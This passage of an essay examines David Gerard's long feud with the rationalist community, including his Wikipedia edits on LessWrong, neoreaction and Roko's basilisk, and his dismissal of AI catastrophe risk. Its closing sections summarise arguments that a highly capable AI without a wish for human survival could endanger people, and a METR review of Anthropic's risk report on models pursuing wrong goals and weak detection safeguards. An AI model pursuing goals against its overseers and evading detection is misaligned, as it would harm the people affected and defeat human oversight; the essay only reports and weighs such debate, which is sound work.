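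In a 2016 survey of 3,060 users, 28 called themselves neoreactionaries and 664 called themselves effective altruists. Neoreactionaries were a very small group, though even 1% is probably far above their share of the general public. A few prolific people can still be conspicuous on a forum, and some users may have found Yarvin persuasive without adopting the label. The survey doesn't rule out either possibility.

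Gerard also relied on the case of Anissimov, who told TracingWoodgrains that he began reading Yarvin around 2008 but hid it from his colleagues at Yudkowsky's institute. After he left, he tried to win over other rationalists but found them uninterested. They linked to his new blog at first, then backed away from it, and he ended up an outcast. Anissimov gave this account years later and has an interest in how people remember him, but it fits what Yudkowsky and Alexander wrote about the movement at the time.

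The EA Forum reader who thought TracingWoodgrains had understated the connection between rationalists and neoreactionaries was mainly concerned with the present. They doubted that the two were still separate groups, and mentioned the recent Manifest conference and an afterparty of Yarvin's. If the groups now mix socially, Gerard's suspicions look more plausible than they did in 2016, but a party in the 2020s doesn't show what people discussed on LessWrong a decade earlier.

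The evidence supports the modest claim that LessWrong attracted a small number of neoreactionaries and gave their ideas a hearing. TechCrunch had already reported roughly that. Gerard's editing mostly affected how much space the claim took up, which matters to readers who know nothing else about the site. One LessWrong user recalled finding a few articles there, looking the site up on Wikipedia and getting the impression that it had an odd fixation on the basilisk. A friend of theirs had dismissed everyone on LessWrong as an idiot because of the basilisk, probably after reading the same page.

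### Gerard's replies

In 2017 Gerard returned to LessWrong, where users were discussing the article. One asked whether he denied that he was among the site's most vocal critics, or that much of what reliable sources wrote about it had come from him. The same user complained that he mentioned the site's neoreactionaries but not its communists, and that he removed references to effective altruism, though people there discussed it at least a hundred times as much as the basilisk.

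Gerard replied that the real complaint was "you are editing about us in a way we don't like". He wrote that cranks of every sort accuse sceptical editors of a conflict of interest to avoid discussing the sources, and that one had accused him of working for the National Security Agency. No doubt he often faces such accusations, but his reply doesn't answer the question about where the sources got their information. Another user told him that he had dismissed the charge without addressing it. A user who was planning a complaint to Wikipedia conceded that this part would be the hardest to prove.

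According to TracingWoodgrains, Gerard also argued that if the sources referred back to him, this only made him a subject-matter expert. He did know the subject well after his years on the site, and reporters are right to consult experts. But when several publications consult the same expert, they provide only one independent opinion, and an expert who then cites them on Wikipedia is citing his own opinion.

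The dispute came up again on Wikipedia in 2019, when an editor asked whether the neoreaction section was necessary and Gerard asked what the reliable sources said. Another editor, PDVk, deleted the section, arguing that every source for it had copied either RationalWiki or earlier versions of the Wikipedia article. That was an overstatement, since TechCrunch was an exception. Gerard called PDVk a conspiracy theorist, asked for proof and sought help at the noticeboard for fringe theories. The section stayed. In another dispute, over effective altruism, Gerard denied being as partisan as the people he argued with. Being an advocate for fringe movements, he wrote, was "not symmetrical with not being an advocate" for them. But Gerard had been campaigning against the rationalists for years, so his answer was less fair than it would have been from an editor who merely doubted their ideas.

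### The article today

TracingWoodgrains wrote in 2024 that the article was still largely Gerard's work. By late 2026 other editors had changed it considerably. It now has a paragraph on effective altruism and an account of the 2018 relaunch, with LessWrong's own history page as one of the sources. The passage on neoreaction says the site attracted "some individuals affiliated with" the movement, adds that Yudkowsky has strongly rejected it, and gives the figure of 28 out of 3,060. The source for the first claim is a June 2016 article from the news site Fusion, published three months before Riggio's essay. Riggio's essay is still cited, but only as evidence that Yudkowsky rejects neoreaction.

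Some of what Gerard fought for remains in the article. The basilisk has its own paragraph, which mentions the five-year ban and cites LessWrong's page on the subject for Yudkowsky's response. One LessWrong user, who considered the old version horrendous, now finds the article "kind of reasonable (though still not great)".

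## Mockery and the dismissal of AI risk

Gerard's critics dislike his tone as much as his editing. RationalWiki, unlike Wikipedia, did not require him to sound neutral, and critics accuse him and his fellow editors there of mocking ideas they hadn't tried to understand.

### RationalWiki's jokes

Yudkowsky made the best-known version of this complaint while he and Gerard were still on good terms. They were discussing RationalWiki's article on cold fusion, a supposed nuclear reaction at fairly low temperatures. The article opened by saying that people now mainly used the idea to swindle the unwary. Yudkowsky didn't believe in cold fusion either, but he advised, in a line quoted by TracingWoodgrains, that "the right to mock has to be earned, not stolen".

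Yudkowsky wanted the article to begin with the failure to reproduce the experiments, followed by the lack of a theory that could explain them, then scientists' opinions, and only then the swindlers and the jokes. Swindlers attach themselves to true ideas as readily as to false ones, so a reader can learn almost nothing from their presence about whether an idea is true. Some scams use the word "quantum", for example, though quantum physics is sound. Yudkowsky thought that leading with the swindlers was a way of bullying people into agreement. Gerard thanked him and deleted the line about scams.

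Another LessWrong user defended the jokes because many people would close a page that had no humour near the top. One reply was that people also close a page when they suspect it is mocking them, and that the very readers who were considering believing in cold fusion would do so. A further reply was that only committed believers would feel mocked, and no article was likely to persuade them anyway. Neither side had any evidence, but ridicule may well work better as a warning to bystanders than as an answer to believers, and RationalWiki was mostly writing for bystanders.

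Vladimir_M, who had complained about RationalWiki's deference to mainstream opinion, also accused its writers of making "no serious effort to study such topics dispassionately" and of resorting to "ignorant sneering and mocking". Gerard was not ignorant about LessWrong, though, since he had read every post in its main section. He defended RationalWiki by saying that LessWrong was trying to raise the general standard of reasoning, while RationalWiki dealt with the "toxic waste spills".

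The charge is stronger in the case of effective altruism. Gerard created RationalWiki's article on it in April 2014, describing the movement as prosperous libertarians who told each other "what wonderful human beings they are" because they took rapacious jobs but chose their charities well. A few months later, an effective altruist tried to add more of the movement's view, and Gerard reverted the edit. Piper then tried too, and another user undid the edit. TracingWoodgrains writes that this feud bothers him more than Gerard's others because effective altruists "consistently respond in good faith" to criticism, and those who edited the article had believed RationalWiki's assurances that it would respect constructive changes.

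The insults accompany two arguments. Someone who takes a harmful job in order to give away the salary has to subtract the harm from the good, and a movement that compares charities may neglect the political causes of the problems they treat. Effective altruists have replies to both. RationalWiki said it existed to analyse and refute bad ideas, and refuting a case requires stating it first, even though the site never promised its targets equal space. One reverted edit proves little about Gerard.

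### The quarrel over Roko's basilisk

Yudkowsky later accused Gerard of lying systematically about Roko's basilisk, a much more serious charge than bad manners. The LessWrong post *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* gives the clearest account of what RationalWiki got wrong. RationalWiki introduced the basilisk as an argument that "people should subscribe to particular singularitarian ideas", or even give money to support them. Roko had argued the opposite, that nobody should build an AI of the kind Yudkowsky proposed because it might punish people who had failed to donate.

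The post complains that RationalWiki and similar sites claimed that people used the basilisk to raise money but never gave an example, and that other publications repeated the claim. Frightening people into donating with a bad argument is far worse than running a forum where somebody once posted one.

LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* also blames RationalWiki for spreading the assumption that Yudkowsky banned the topic because LessWrong's users believed in it. Most commenters on Roko's post rejected it at once, though a reader of the *Misconceptions* post recalled one person whom the idea had left "hideously upset". Yudkowsky later explained on Reddit that he had been shocked that Roko thought he had invented a harmful idea and immediately published it. He called it foolish to have shouted at Roko and deleted the post without making clear that he didn't think Roko was right.

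Yudkowsky's own conduct did much to cause the misunderstanding of the basilisk. After the webcomic xkcd joked about it in 2014, he wrote a long complaint about RationalWiki on Reddit. A moderator temporarily removed it as a "personal vendetta". In the LessWrong thread *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, the user V_V thought Yudkowsky had no grounds to complain that people got the story from RationalWiki when "he has censored any discussion about it on LessWrong for years". Another user replied that someone who helps to cause a misrepresentation may still object to it.

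According to Sandifer, Gerard preserved the deleted discussion and put it on RationalWiki, which gave outsiders a better source than rumour. By 2021 RationalWiki's article, also called *Roko's basilisk*, stated that LessWrong's main contributors "disclaim the basilisk itself", though they hold beliefs on which it depends. This is a fair summary. To show that Gerard lied, Yudkowsky would need a statement that Gerard knew to be false. The misleading introduction doesn't qualify, since the *Misconceptions* post itself suggests that the introduction's writers had misread a dense argument.

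### A joke on a noticeboard

Gerard made a worse claim on Wikipedia, in an argument over whether a list of prominent effective altruists should highlight one who was caught up in a minor scandal. He asked for help at the noticeboard for fringe theories and wrote that effective altruism belonged there because it "keeps assessing 'give all your money to avert Roko's basilisk'" as an extremely valuable form of charity.

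Effective altruists do rank AI risk highly, but for another reason. Open Philanthropy, for years the movement's largest funder, argued in 2016 that advanced AI might arrive within decades, that accidents or misuse could do enormous damage, and that few people were working on the problem. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make a more extreme case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* summarises their argument as being that nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI want what people want. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* explains that an AI much more capable than people and able to carry out long-term plans would endanger them if it had no particular wish for them to survive, even if it did not hate them.

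None of this involves blackmail, and AI risk researchers mostly worry about an AI whose makers failed to control its goals, not a benevolent one. Someone who gave money out of fear of the basilisk would want to speed AI up, whereas much of the money effective altruists give is meant to make AI safer or slow it down.

Gerard may have been joking, using the basilisk as shorthand for any AI catastrophe. Readers of a website devoted to mockery would have taken it that way. But he was asking volunteers, many of whom knew nothing about the subject, to treat a movement as a fringe theory, and he gave the remark as the reason. He had also worked on the basilisk article for years, so he is unlikely to have confused the two ideas.

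### Whether a critic owes anyone an argument

Gerard's general defence is that a critic of a fringe movement is not in the same position as its advocate. He is right. A person who claims that a machine will kill everyone ought to support that claim, while a person who doubts it does not need a rival theory. There are also far more strange claims than anyone has time to refute, and believers will usually spend more time on them than sceptics. A formal debate can also make experts seem divided over a bad idea.

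Gerard learned this kind of criticism by fighting Scientology, work he described as "basic social hygiene". The Church of Scientology tried to make his web host reveal who ran his site. Patiently discussing doctrine would have been beside the point with an organisation that behaved like that.

The rationalists never treated him that way, but they did make their ideas hard to examine. RationalWiki joked that "You should try reading the Sequences" was LessWrong's way of swearing at people, and a user defended the joke by noting that the essays ran to roughly a million words. Even critics who want to argue have had trouble, and Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that "there is no standard argument to respond to". They had a stake in the matter, since people were accusing their own AI company of endangering the world, but they still answered Yudkowsky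 and Soares's book. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reviewed the same book for Lawfare, a site about law and national security, and treated its conclusion as depending on questions that people can investigate.

In the early 2010s, a busy person could reasonably ignore AI risk because few people outside a small online circle were making the case for it, but that has changed. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. AI companies now publish assessments of catastrophic risk, the British government has an institute that tests their models, and outside organisations review the results. These people and institutions could all be wrong, but they are not a fringe. By the standard of social normality that Gerard applied to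 cryonics, he ought to take AI risk more seriously than he did in 2014.

Some of AI's other critics still treat the question as settled. On a May 2026 episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, guest Nathalie Maréchal spoke of an "overwhelming scientific consensus" that such fears were "cuckoo". Such a consensus is hard to reconcile with the signatures of Hinton and Bengio. Many researchers do reject their view, so the question is disputed.

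Gerard doesn't owe the rationalists a debate, since nobody has to argue with people they find repellent. But he publishes about AI almost every day, and his readers rely on him to tell them what to worry about. If he tells them not to worry about catastrophe, he is making a forecast and should give them reasons for it.

### What he says about AI

Most of Gerard's commentary concerns money. *The AI Scam and the Coming Crash*, a September 2026 interview with the New Zealand podcast 1/200, presents AI as the cryptocurrency promoters' next scam. According to the host's summary, Gerard stressed that AI is mainly a financial story, that the large language models behind the best-known chatbots cannot support a viable industry, and that insiders are prolonging the boom to sell worthless shares before it ends. He expects something worse than a recession. Another podcast, Stupid Sexy Privacy, introduced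 him as explaining how venture capitalists fund the scam.

In September 2025 Gerard published a post called "OpenAI fights the evil scheming AI! — which doesn't exist yet". That month, on SneerClub, a forum for mocking rationalists, he also linked to *New Scientist*'s review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, whose headline rejected the book's conclusion outright. He commented, "They don't recommend it." Linking to a review is a good way to warn readers off a book, but it leaves the reviewer to make the argument.

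Other critics go further and say that talk of doom helps the AI companies. *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (fromjason.xyz, 2025) quotes Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who called the AI apocalypse "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that distracts from the problems regulators should be solving. The companies do sometimes cite danger as a reason to keep building. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the best argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need for defences against other AIs, and that OpenAI would concentrate on deploying such defences (quoted in Willison, 2026). Pachocki also called racing ahead at all costs absurd.

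Yudkowsky does not fit this theory well. In The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, he says that he would count his book a success only if it helped bring about a treaty to shut AI down. It is hard to see how that would help anyone sell shares. And even if every company profited from the fear of AI, the fear could still be justified, just as the fear of burglary can be justified even though locksmiths profit from it.

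Critics of AI often conflate three claims: that AI companies lose money, that their systems don't work well, and that those systems pose no risk of catastrophe.

### The bubble and the price of bitcoin

Many others agree with Gerard's first claim. The Carnegie Endowment's *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* features an interview with the writer Ed Zitron, who made a similar case in 2025. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *What are the consequences of an AI economic crash?* (2026) described growing uncertainty about whether the industry could earn enough to justify its investments.

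The accounts for the third quarter of 2026 contain evidence for both sides. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, took in $17 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, and had an operating loss of $567 million, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The company had made an operating profit the quarter before. But it had committed to spending about $895 billion, or about thirteen years of revenue at that quarter's rate. OpenAI was in worse shape, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Customers are clearly paying for these products, so "scam" is the wrong word for the business as a whole, but Gerard could still be right that it cannot pay for what it has promised to build.

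Gerard is vaguer about when the crash will come. Early in 2026 a reader asked what would set it off and whether investors could just keep pretending. Gerard answered that AI was one part of an unstable pile of bad assets, and that the institutions meant to contain a crisis had been weakened. Another reader added that power companies and chip suppliers want real money, and that lenders who have accepted shares as collateral call in their loans when the share price falls. This is a sensible account of how a bubble bursts, but without a date the forecast is hard to prove wrong.

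TracingWoodgrains counts the rise in bitcoin's price against Gerard's judgement. He writes that Gerard could have written his later books in luxurious early retirement if he had hedged his criticism with a small investment. Anyone who took Gerard's mockery as investment advice missed a more than eight-thousandfold increase. But TracingWoodgrains quotes no prediction by Gerard about the price. The rise shows that contempt for an asset's sellers is a poor guide to its price, but it does not refute Gerard's complaints about the sellers.

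AI share prices should be treated with the same caution. Two months after Gerard said that insiders were trying to unload worthless equity, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares to the public (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). By early December the shares traded about 45% above the offer price. Two weeks of trading don't show whether the company is sound, and bitcoin's rise isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

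### Whether the systems work

In the caption to his 2024 interview, Stilgherrian wrote that Gerard was ready for the AI revolution, "except it won't happen". In the notes to *The 9pm S-Bend of Technology with David Gerard* (February 2026), he told AI enthusiasts that "we do not believe your claims".

Gerard's blog has supplied many specific examples. In autumn 2025 he wrote about invented references in a Canadian education report, a British government trial in which Microsoft's assistant did not raise productivity, and a finding that AI got 45% of news wrong. One of his titles contains a good argument: "If AI coding is so good … where are the little apps?" If the tools made programmers much faster, many new small programs should have appeared. In November Gerard accused Oxford of pretending that AI benchmarks "are science, not marketing", a fair suspicion about tests that companies use in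 their advertising.

By late 2026 the evidence no longer depended on benchmarks. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that in October its agents finished, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. The systems remain unreliable, as Gerard complains, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis found in November that OpenAI's newest flagship model guessed at 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. But systems that make up references can also prove theorems, so "AI doesn't work" is no longer a defensible summary.

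### Whether they are dangerous

The companies' losses have little bearing on the third claim. A crash would probably slow research by cutting off funding, which would reduce the danger for a while. But it would not erase existing models or stop governments from paying for new ones, and a company short of cash might well spend less on safety.

The capability of the systems matters much more, since a machine that can't carry out a plan can't carry out a disastrous one. This is the best reason Gerard could give for his lack of worry, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, used a similar one in October 2026. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right,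 mainly because the models were not yet capable enough.

To that extent Gerard's "doesn't exist yet" holds up. But METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. If the danger is low because the models' abilities are limited, it will grow as they improve. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

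A system also doesn't have to be clever to cause a disaster, as Gerard himself has noticed. In November 2025 he attacked a plan to use AI for "shortcuts on reactor safety". A person can consistently share Gerard's fear of what happens when people trust machines that don't work and Yudkowsky's fear of machines that work too well.
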